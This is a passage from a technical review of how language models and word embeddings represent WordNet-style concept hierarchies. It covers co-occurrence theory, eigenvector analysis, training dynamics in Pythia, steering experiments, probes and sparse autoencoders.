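M is 0 when a pair occurs together exactly as often as chance predicts, and positive when it occurs together more often than that. It always lies between −2 and 2.

For each distance from zero to six links, the researchers sampled 5,000 pairs and averaged M. The average fell roughly exponentially:

M ≈ 1.967 × e^(−1.235 × number of links)

On this curve, words one link apart occur together about 1.8 times as often as chance predicts, words two links apart about 1.2 times as often, and words three links apart only 1.05 times as often. M also fell with distance among pairs whose shared ancestor was at the same depth, so the decline isn't just due to close pairs sharing a more specific ancestor.

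These are averages, and the theory assigns the average to every pair of words at a given distance. Real pairs differ a lot. For example, "dog" surely occurs with "cat" more often than with most other words four links away.

### From word counts to vectors

Word2vec learns vectors by giving words that occur near each other a larger dot product. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, replaced its training objective with an approximation that they could solve exactly. With suitable weights for the word pairs, training then amounts to minimising

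sum over all pairs of words i and j of (w_i · w_j − M_ij)²

where w_i is the vector for word i. In other words, the dot products should match the table of M values as closely as possible. On two billion tokens of Wikipedia text, the simplified method closely matched word2vec, both in how it learned and in the vectors it produced.

The vectors usually have too few dimensions to match the table perfectly. The best they can do is to use the table's leading eigenvectors. An eigenvector here is a list with one number per word. Multiplying the table by this list gives the same list again, scaled by a constant called the eigenvalue. Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate for every word:

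coordinate of a word = √eigenvalue × the word's number in the eigenvector

The larger the eigenvalue, the more the word vectors differ along that direction. Nava and Wyart calculated the vectors from the table in this way instead of training word2vec, and kept 2,048 directions to match the size of Gemma 2B's vectors.

### Seven words worked through

Nava and Wyart illustrate their theory with a small tree. Organism is at the top, with plant and animal below it. Flower and tree are below plant, and bird and fish are below animal. The fitted curve gives M for each pair from the number of links between them:

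| Links | Example | M |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | flower and flower | 1.97 |
| 1 | flower and plant | 0.57 |
| 2 | flower and tree | 0.17 |
| 3 | flower and animal | 0.05 |
| 4 | flower and bird | 0.01 |

Filling in the 7 × 7 table with these values and calculating its eigenvectors gives four leading directions:

| Eigenvalue | organism | plant | animal | flower | tree | bird | fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
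| 3.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 2.71 | 0 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0.39 | 0.39 | −0.39 | −0.39 |
| 1.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |

All words have the same sign in the first direction, so it barely distinguishes the branches. The second separates plants from animals, with organism at zero because it is equally close to both. The third and fourth separate flower from tree and bird from fish. The other three directions, with eigenvalues 1.73, 1.20 and 1.06, mainly contrast levels of the hierarchy, such as organism with the four most specific words.

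The broad split has a larger eigenvalue because more words contribute to it. The split between flower and tree involves only those two words, and its eigenvalue is 1.97 − 0.17 = 1.80. The split between plants and animals puts flower, tree and plant on the same side, so their positive M values with one another add to the eigenvalue. The M values between the two sides reduce it, but they are small because those words are further apart.

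Nava and Wyart proved that this holds for any tree in which every concept above the bottom level has two children and all branches are equally deep, if M is positive and falls with distance. In such a tree, the strongest split at a higher branching point has an eigenvalue at least as large as that of the strongest split further down. The proof relies on symmetry: swapping the plant and animal branches leaves all the distances unchanged, so the eigenvectors must follow the division into two branches. WordNet is lopsided, so its branches fit the theory only approximately.

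### Tests on sampled trees

To test the prediction on real words, Nava and Wyart used the symmetrical 15-word trees they had sampled from WordNet. They compared the leading eigenvectors that the theory predicts for each tree with those of the actual word vectors. Individual eigenvectors are hard to compare because those with equal eigenvalues, such as flower–tree and bird–fish, can mix freely. So they measured how much the space spanned by the first k predicted eigenvectors overlaps with the space spanned by the first k actual ones. A score of 1 means complete overlap, and random directions would score k/15 on average.

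One control shuffled the vectors across the whole vocabulary. The other shuffled them only among the 15 words of each tree, which is stricter because it keeps the same words and changes only their positions. The vectors calculated from Wikipedia and the output vectors of Gemma 2B both matched the theory substantially better than either control. The Gemma result is more impressive because its vectors were not used to fit the curve. A different curve, with M falling as a power of distance, also beat both controls.

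The thousands of trees are weaker evidence than they seem, because only 21 top words had enough suitable descendants, and trees under the same top word share many words. With seven-word trees, 144 top words qualified, and most still did better than the stricter control.

The test also covers only small sets of words. Karkada and colleagues found that the leading directions across the whole vocabulary correspond to topics. The split between plants and animals can be the clearest difference among fifteen organism words yet account for little of the variation among all nouns.

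### Does co-occurrence also explain the right angles?

Nava and Wyart then repeated Park and colleagues' test of the angle between a parent's vector and the step to its child. They applied it to Gemma's whitened output vectors and to theoretical vectors calculated from the fitted curve. In both cases, the cosines clustered near zero. The angles for the theoretical vectors were close to 90 degrees but not exactly 90, even though those vectors contain no noise.

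The researchers built the theoretical vectors from WordNet, not from real text. They used the curve to convert the distances between concepts into M values, so the hierarchy was there from the start. The experiment shows that co-occurrence of this form is sufficient for near-right angles. To show that actual word counts also produce them, the researchers would have to run the same test on the vectors calculated from Wikipedia, and they do not report doing so.

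They also compared true parents with random ones, but even nonsense categories would pass this control. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) also considers the comparison largely trivial. Nava and Wyart's other control is better. They estimated each concept from a separate 70% sample of its words and shuffled all the vectors, which moved the cosines away from zero. Their word list has only one word per concept, so if they used it here, as their description suggests, a sample that left out "dog" could not still contain "dogs". That would remove one of the main doubts about Park and colleagues' version of this control.

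### Do the two explanations compete?

The two explanations for the hierarchy mostly don't conflict, because they answer different questions. Park and colleagues ask what a concept vector must look like if adding it changes one concept and leaves others alone. Their answer doesn't depend on how the model learned its vectors. Nava and Wyart ask how training could produce such an arrangement, and their theory doesn't require adding vectors. Training on text could produce the geometry through co-occurrence, and the geometry could then have the effects that Park and colleagues describe.

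The two accounts differ on how exact the right angles should be. In Park and colleagues' theory they are exact, and any deviation means the model or the estimate falls short of the ideal. Nava and Wyart expect small deviations even under ideal conditions. Both accounts predict cosines near zero, so telling them apart would take very precise measurements.

They also differ on what right angles are evidence of. Nava and Wyart argue that finding them in a model doesn't show that it has a special mechanism for handling hierarchies. This seems correct, since their theoretical vectors come close to the same angles without such a mechanism. They also conclude that the organisation may be useful to the model but doesn't arise because it is useful. The evidence for this is weaker. A language model uses its output vectors to predict words, so learning which words occur together is hard to separate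 from becoming useful for prediction. The theory also covers only word2vec-style training, and Nava and Wyart acknowledge that extending it to modern language models remains a challenge, so for Gemma they have shown a resemblance but not its cause.

A more direct test would be to train two small language models, one on ordinary text and one on text in which some words have swapped contexts but kept their frequencies. If "trout" took over the contexts of "oak", its vector should move to join those of the plant words. Nguyen and colleagues took a similar approach for CLIP in their simulations with scrambled captions.

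### Why whitening matters for only one of the results

Nava and Wyart's trees matched the theory with or without whitening, whereas Park and colleagues' right angles disappeared without it. These findings are compatible because Nava and Wyart tested which words group together, while Park and colleagues tested exact angles.

For example, suppose bird is at (2, 1), fish at (2, −1), flower at (−2, 1) and tree at (−2, −1). The average of the two animals is (2, 0), and the step from there to bird is (0, 1), which is perpendicular to it. A change of coordinates that adds half of each word's first entry to its second moves the words to (2, 2), (2, 0), (−2, 0) and (−2, −2). The animal average is now (2, 1) and the step to bird is still (0, 1), so their cosine has risen from 0 to 0.45. But the direction in which the four words vary most still separates bird and fish from flower and tree.

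A more extreme change, such as stretching a direction unrelated to meaning, could destroy the grouping too. This evidently doesn't happen in Gemma, since the vectors still beat both controls when centred but not whitened. That check covered only the grouping. Nava and Wyart tested for right angles using whitened Gemma vectors, so their result doesn't contradict Park and colleagues' finding.

### Are broad distinctions learned first?

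A large eigenvalue means that a split is prominent in the finished vectors. In some networks, it also means that the network learns the split early. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked this out for networks that learn the properties of things, such as that a canary can fly. Their networks had two layers of weights and no non-linear steps, which made the mathematics solvable. Starting from very small weights, the time to learn a distinction is about

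time ≈ (τ / s) × ln(s / ε)

where s is the strength of the distinction in the data, ε is its small starting value in the network and τ sets the speed of learning. Doubling the strength roughly halves the time. In data with a hierarchy, broad distinctions are stronger because they affect more items, so the network separates animals from plants before it separates birds from fish. In a network with only one layer of weights, everything develops at about the same time.

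The theory also predicts temporary mistakes. Partway through training, the network has learned that a salmon is an animal but not yet which kind, and it rates "can fly" as more likely for salmon than it did at the start. The rating falls again once the network separates birds from fish.

Saxe and colleagues' networks needed a list of properties for each item, whereas word2vec needs only text. Karkada and colleagues found nearly the same formula for their version of word2vec, with eigenvalues in place of s. If a model learned only the seven words above, the split between plants and animals (2.71) would emerge in about two thirds of the time that the split between flower and tree (1.80) would take.

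It is less clear whether language models also learn broad groups first. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies similar mathematics to a simplified model of next-word prediction. In one version, where the training objective weights errors differently, the model learned all the distinctions at the same time. The order therefore depends on the details of training as well as on the text. Among the networks discussed so far, AlexNet, which learned from pictures, is the clearest example of learning broad groups first.

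### When do categories appear in Pythia?

Pythia's developers published 154 snapshots of each model from its 143,000-step training run. He et al. used 32 of them and trained new supersense probes on Pythia-160M's output vectors at each one. They counted a category as decodable once the probe's balanced accuracy had been at least 0.55, and at least 0.05 above its starting value, for three snapshots in a row.

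Median accuracy rose from chance (0.499) to 0.874 at the end of training. All 35 categories became decodable between steps 128 and 1,000 (0.1% to 0.7% of the way through training). For 33 of them, the largest gain between two snapshots also fell in this period. In Pythia-1B, the median category became decodable at step 512 and the last ones at step 2,000.

The researchers also looked for when the output vectors changed most. They described the vectors from all 32 snapshots as sums of shared features and tracked how the features grew, faded and changed direction. In all three Pythia models they studied, several kinds of change coincided between steps 512 and about 1,600, which is 0.4–1.1% of training. They say in their summary that the WordNet categories emerged in this window, but more than half of the categories in Pythia-160M were already decodable by step 256. The categories therefore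 began to appear before the window and kept improving during it.

He and colleagues tested in three ways whether simple token properties could explain this early rise:

- They trained a probe on a token's frequency, length, spacing, type and vector length alone. It predicted some categories well early on, but from step 512 the median accuracy with the full vectors was higher.
- They replaced each category with random tokens that matched its members on these properties.
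- They shuffled the category labels among tokens with similar properties.

By step 512, 33 of the 35 categories exceeded the 95th percentile of both the random sets and the shuffled labels, and by step 1,000 all of them did. Each control had only 20 random repetitions per category, so the percentiles are rough, and the researchers did not run the controls on Pythia-1B. Still, these properties are unlikely to explain the result.

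Lexical leakage doesn't explain the timing either. Splitting the tokens by lemma changed accuracy at steps 256 and 512 by no more than 0.005 for the median category, and 34 categories were still decodable by step 1,000.

The early date fits the co-occurrence account. Earlier work cited by He and colleagues found that language models first learn how common each word is, then roughly which word follows which, and only later make better use of context. If the categories come largely from simple word statistics, they should appear during these early stages. But because supersenses have no levels, the experiment can't show whether the model learned "animal" before "mammal".

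### What the date does not tell us

A model may learn a category before that category appears in the output vectors. These vectors are applied only at the last step of the computation, to hidden states that can already contain information the model cannot yet use in its output.

He and colleagues showed this with grammar. They gave Pythia-6.9B prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet", where the next word should be "are", not "is". By step 512, a probe could tell almost perfectly from the final hidden state whether the subject was singular or plural, but the model still chose between the two words at chance. Replacing its output vectors with those from any other intermediate snapshot didn't help, which suggests that the hidden states also had to change before the model could express the distinction.

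In other cases, later output vectors did help. Combining Pythia-1B's hidden states from step 256 with its output vectors from step 1,000 considerably improved its predictions of Wikipedia text in nine languages. At step 256, the output vectors were lagging behind the hidden states.

The timing also depends on the training settings. In one experiment, He and colleagues trained 31-million-parameter models that differed only in the learning rate of their output vectors. Each fourfold increase in that rate halved the number of steps a typical feature of the output vectors took to peak, from 128 to 64 to 32. The final losses were nearly the same. They ran each setting once and tested only small models, so the exact numbers may not carry over to larger ones.

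We don't yet know whether WordNet's categories appear first in Pythia's output vectors or elsewhere in the model. The grammar experiments concern singular and plural, and the supersense probes examined only the output vectors, where "animal" became decodable within the first thousand training steps. Pythia uses separate vectors for input tokens, which could have acquired the categories at a different time, and its inner layers may have separated animals from other things earlier.

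## Does the hierarchy appear in a model's inner layers, and does the model use it?

In several language models, a linear method can read a concept's parent from the inner layers. Researchers can often change which parent the model names by altering those layers, which is better evidence that the model uses the hierarchy than a probe's accuracy is. But sometimes altering the layers barely changes the answer even though the parent can be read from them, and the best evidence from altering layers comes from hierarchies other than WordNet.

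### From "Tokyo" to "Japan"

A probe can find information that no later layer reads. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, therefore tested decoding and steering with the same vectors. They gave a model a prompt asking for the parent of an item such as Tokyo. Let s be the vector for the last token of "Tokyo" at an earlier layer, and o the average vector for the tokens of "Japan" at a later layer. The layers in between make o depend on s in a complicated way, but for small changes a linear map is a reasonable approximation:

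o ≈ Ws + b

Sakata and colleagues obtained W by calculating how each entry of o responds to a small change in each entry of s, then averaging the results over eight examples. W therefore describes part of the model's own computation, whereas an ordinary probe would learn W from labelled examples.

Running the map backwards gives each parent a direction in the space of its children's vectors:

v_Japan = average of W⁺(o − b) over examples whose parent is Japan, rescaled to length 1

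W⁺ is an approximate inverse of W. For Llama 3.1 8B, the map runs from layer 12 to layer 21, and W⁺ keeps 160 of the 4,096 dimensions. To decode a child's parent, the researchers choose the parent whose direction has the largest product with the child's vector. To steer the model from Japan to France, they add a multiple of v_France − v_Japan to the vector for "Tokyo" at every layer. Steering succeeds if the model then gives "France" a higher probability than "Japan".

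Sakata and colleagues tested four models on places, people, organisations, research topics and organisms. Only the organisms came from Park and colleagues' data, and Sakata's team rearranged them by Linnaean biological groups. They kept only the pairs that a model answered correctly in a multiple-choice test, so the scores describe relations the model could already identify.

They also held out whole subtrees. For places, they estimated the map from Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested it on Asia and Africa. This split is stricter than holding out individual words. But the direction for Japan still has to come from pairs that name Japan, so holding out subtrees tests the map more than it tests the parent directions.

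These are the averages over the five domains for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Source of the directions | Decoding accuracy | Steering success |
|---|---|---|
| Child-to-parent map | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Linear classifier trained on the children | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Average of each parent's children | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Random directions of the same length | – | 0.0014 |

The random directions show that not every push of this size changes the model's answer. But they are easy to beat, because a random direction in 4,096 dimensions barely overlaps with any relevant direction. The linear classifier is a harder control because its directions also come from labelled children. The map probably steers better because it is built from directions that affect later layers.

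The success rate of 0.56 compares only the new parent with the old one. A third answer could still beat both, so the model may have given the new answer less than 56% of the time. In a related test, the new parent ranked first among all the options in 31% of cases, up from 1% before the edit. The edits also made 21% of previously correct answers wrong when the researchers applied them to items with a different parent.

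### What the shuffled parents rule out

As a control for decoding, Sakata and colleagues kept the map and the parent directions but assigned each test child a wrong parent from the same domain and depth. Accuracy across the four models fell from 0.74–0.84 to 0.007–0.018. They take this as evidence that the method does more than tell specific concepts from general ones.

That conclusion is right, but the original accuracy already supported it, because the method chooses among parents at a single depth. The control was also bound to give a low score, because if 75% of the predictions match the true parent, at most 25% can match a wrong one. A stricter control would calculate the map and the directions from shuffled pairs, then check how well they recover the shuffled labels for new children.

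### Decoding without steering

In Qwen3 14B, decoding accuracy was 0.74, about the same as in Llama 3.1 8B, but steering succeeded only 35% of the time. For organisms, decoding accuracy was 0.76 and steering succeeded 12% of the time. The vectors clearly contain information about the parent, but pushing along these directions has little effect on the answer. Sakata and colleagues chose the strength of the push separately for each model, so the difference isn't explained by a shared strength that suited Qwen3 poorly.

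The prompt may explain part of the weak steering. The main experiments used a multiple-choice prompt that listed the possible parents. With a plainer prompt of examples followed by an unfinished sentence such as "panther is a", average steering success rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.47 to 0.72 in Qwen3 8B. In Qwen3 14B, even steering with the simple averages of children succeeded 54% of the time for organisms, up from 15%. Weak steering with one prompt is therefore not good evidence that a model never uses the information.

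Whether an edit worked also depended on the layer. Editing only layers 1 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B worked 40% of the time, but editing only layers 12 to 21 worked 4% of the time, even though the researchers could decode the parent well at layer 12. By then, the model may have already copied the information it needs from "Tokyo" to later words in the prompt. What remains at "Tokyo" would still be easy to decode but have little effect.

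Further training can also lower steering scores more than decoding scores. The Llama models trained to follow instructions scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower than the original versions on decoding and 0.07 to 0.10 lower on steering.

### Different domains, different subspaces

In Llama 3.1 8B, a single map for all domains and depths still decoded parents with 0.66 accuracy, but steering success fell to 0.36. With one map per domain, decoding accuracy was 0.72 and steering success was 0.51. When the researchers applied a map from one domain to another, decoding often remained fairly accurate, but steering success dropped sharply. They conclude that the directions that affect the answers lie in a different subspace for each domain.

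However, the domains also differ in how their items are related. Tokyo is a part of Japan, Babe Ruth is an instance of a baseball player, and only the organisms clearly follow WordNet's "is a kind of" relation (hypernymy). The subspaces may therefore differ partly because the relations do. Comparing organisms with tools and furniture, which are also linked by hypernymy, would test whether the subspaces differ between domains even when the relation is the same.

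Sakata and colleagues also argue that the domains have a similar internal shape. They treated each domain's parent directions as a cloud of points and recorded the distances at which the points join into groups and form loops. The average difference between two domains was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a domain and either random vectors or nouns from ordinary text. But the nouns' vectors did not pass through the inverse map, which could explain some of the gap. Directions calculated for randomly grouped children would be a fairer comparison.

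### Does an edit spread to higher levels?

If a model used its hierarchy consistently, moving Tokyo from Japan to France should also move it from Eastern Asia to Western Europe and from Asia to Europe. Moving it to China should leave the region and continent alone. Sakata and colleagues edited only the direct parent and then asked about each level separately. These are the success rates for places in Llama 3.1 8B:

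| What should change | Country | Region | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country only | 0.42 | 0.85 (unchanged) | 0.85 (unchanged) |
| Country and region | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.85 (unchanged) |
| All three | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.63 |

The edit spreads up the hierarchy, but probably not through the country. In the last row, the continent changed in 63% of cases and the country in 30%, so in at least 33% of cases the continent changed and the country did not. In those cases, the new continent can't have come from the new country. The direction for France probably already contains part of the direction for Europe, much as the vector for "mammal" contains the vector for "animal" in Park and colleagues' theory.

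The 0.85 for answers that should stay the same is less impressive, because an edit that does nothing also leaves them unchanged. Across all five domains, the edits produced only 1,400 of the 4,035 changes they should have (35%). In 86% of the failures, the model's top answer was the same before and after the edit.

### What leaving WordNet made possible

Park and colleagues could study only single-token words, but Sakata and colleagues took their vectors from running text, so they could include names such as Babe Ruth and The New York Times Company. They could also study chains of two or three links. For example, decoding "dolphin" from Llama 3.1 8B correctly gave Cetacea (the group that contains whales and dolphins) but then placed Cetacea under fish instead of mammal.

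But their dataset lacks some of WordNet's advantages as an answer key. They used GPT-5 to generate the people and organisations, and kept those that appear in Wikidata. Each item also has only one parent, so the data can't show how a model handles a concept with two parents, such as dog in WordNet. The steering results are good evidence that language models can use hierarchical information, but they don't show that a model uses WordNet's chain from dog to entity.

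### Hypernyms, hyponyms and a probe's verdict

Diera and Scherp used WordNet to test whether a model's inner layers distinguish four relations between words. They trained a probe at every layer of Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, using the word pairs and short prompts described earlier. The table gives the accuracy for each label, averaged over all layers.

| Label | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
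|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Hyponym | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Hypernym | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Synonym | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Unrelated | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

Larger models did better on every label. Diera and Scherp call synonymy the hardest relation, but Llama's average score was lower for hypernyms. Antonyms were the easiest, although they were among the hardest in the SemCor test by Cao, Yamada and colleagues. One reason may be that Diera and Scherp's pairs include adjectives, which make the relations easier for the probe to classify.

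Diera and Scherp also reversed the pairs, as Cao, Yamada and colleagues did, which turns a hypernym pair into a hyponym pair and vice versa. For Llama, reversing the hypernym pairs lowered accuracy from 0.88 to 0.81, while reversing the hyponym pairs lowered it from 0.89 to 0.65. The smaller models showed the same contrast. They conclude that the models encode hypernymy more robustly. But the correct label for a reversed hyponym pair is "hypernym", so a probe biased towards predicting "hyponym" in uncertain cases would produce the same pattern.

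Next, to find the features behind each relation, they trained a new probe on the features of a sparse autoencoder, the method that Olson and colleagues used on the image model DINOv2. For each relation in Llama, they took the 256 features (out of 32,768) that the probe weighted most heavily. Adding the hypernym features to unrelated pairs raised the share that the probe labelled as hypernyms by 69 percentage points. For hyponyms the increase was 75 points.

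The paper most emphasises its finding that hypernymy resists feature removal and hyponymy does not. The evidence for this is mixed. After removal, the probe's margin in favour of the right relation fell by only 0.18 for hypernyms but by 0.94 for hyponyms, in standardised units. The shares of pairs that lost their correct label were much closer, at 35% for hypernyms and 41% for hyponyms. The probe was also less accurate on hypernyms before removal, so it had fewer correct labels to lose. The two relations therefore differ mainly in how far the probe's confidence fell, and much less in how often its label changed.

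These interventions affect only the probe, not the model's output. A linear probe's score is a weighted sum of the features, so removing the features with the largest weights will usually change the score, whether or not the language model uses them. Removing random features had less than a tenth of the effect, but the probe gives most random features little weight, so this comparison doesn't show that the model uses the high-weight features either. Diera and Scherp say that they measured effects on the probe and make no claim about the words the model predicts. Park and colleagues' intervention table has a similar limit.

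### Why related categories are hard for sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders could, in principle, find a hierarchy without anyone supplying the categories, but they have trouble with nested categories. For example, under Park and colleagues' theory, "animal" could be (2, 0, 0), "mammal" (2, 1, 0) and "bird" (2, 0, 1). The mammal and bird vectors overlap heavily, with a cosine similarity of 0.8, because both contain the animal vector.

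An autoencoder can reconstruct the mammal vector (2, 1, 0) in two ways. It can add an animal feature to a feature for the step (0, 1, 0), or use one feature that points along (2, 1, 0). Training penalizes using more features, so it favors the single feature. The animal feature then stays off for mammals, although mammals are animals. Researchers call this absorption, and *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) attributes it to this same extra penalty for activating both parent and child.

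In the comparison with WordNet by Olson and colleagues, a low coverage score could mean that the model lacks the category or that, through absorption, the autoencoder has split it among more specific features.

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, tested autoencoders on artificial trees whose structure they knew. Following Park and colleagues' theory, they made features at different levels perpendicular, but they let features at the same level overlap. In the theory itself, the perpendicular vectors are the steps between categories, such as the step from animal to mammal, and the vectors for animal and mammal are far from perpendicular. The existing autoencoders they tried did not recover the trees' structure. Their own design did better by choosing one feature at a time, subtracting it, and looking for the feature that best explains what is left.

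### Building the hierarchy into the autoencoder

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* describes a sparse autoencoder based directly on the geometry that Park and colleagues found with WordNet. Each general feature has its own small autoencoder for more specific features, which can be active only when the general one is. "Corgi" would then be the sum of "dog" and whatever distinguishes corgis from other dogs.

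The researchers trained it on a billion vectors from layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B. It reconstructed the vectors better than a standard autoencoder and showed less absorption on a test involving the first letters of words. The evidence for a hierarchy of meaning consists of examples. One general feature responds to marriage, with divorce and engagement below it, and another responds to the Bay Area, with Stanford below it. These groups make sense, but the relations in them are not hypernymy as WordNet defines it, because divorce is not a kind of marriage and Stanford is not a kind of Bay Area.

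Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, compared this design with five others on vectors that represent pictures. For the other five, they linked a parent feature to a child feature if the parent was active in roughly 90% of the cases where the child was. They then checked whether each child was more specific than its parent by comparing how similar the pictures that activated each feature were to one another.

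To validate the measure, it was applied to the WordNet hierarchy of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, where the child was more specific than its parent in 94% of the links. In the design with the built-in hierarchy, the child was more specific in almost none of the links. Its general features often made sense, but the pictures that activated the specific ones had no clear theme. This shows that forcing features into levels doesn't guarantee a hierarchy of meaning, though it doesn't refute the original examples, which came from a language model.

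Most of the other designs produced hierarchies of about two levels on the image model CLIP. The exception, which was trained to rebuild each vector several times with more features each time, reached five or six levels. Costa and colleagues' design produced no hierarchy, but the test may not suit it, because the links depend on features being active together and this design tends not to activate similar features together. Even when parent and child features were both active, the parent was often weaker when the child was stronger, which is a milder form of absorption.

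Features can also be active together without being related in meaning. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) found a feature for time words such as "today" and "morning" that was weakly active whenever a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" was. The usual rule would make the political feature a child of the time feature. They therefore also require the parent's vector to point in roughly the direction of the child's concept, which they estimate with a probe.

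Some of the groups that Grandien and colleagues found in CLIP would not match WordNet for other reasons. One group had roosters, hens and eggs under "chicken", although an egg is not a kind of chicken. Another had swimming pools and billiard tables under "pool", apparently because CLIP learned from captions that use the same word for both.
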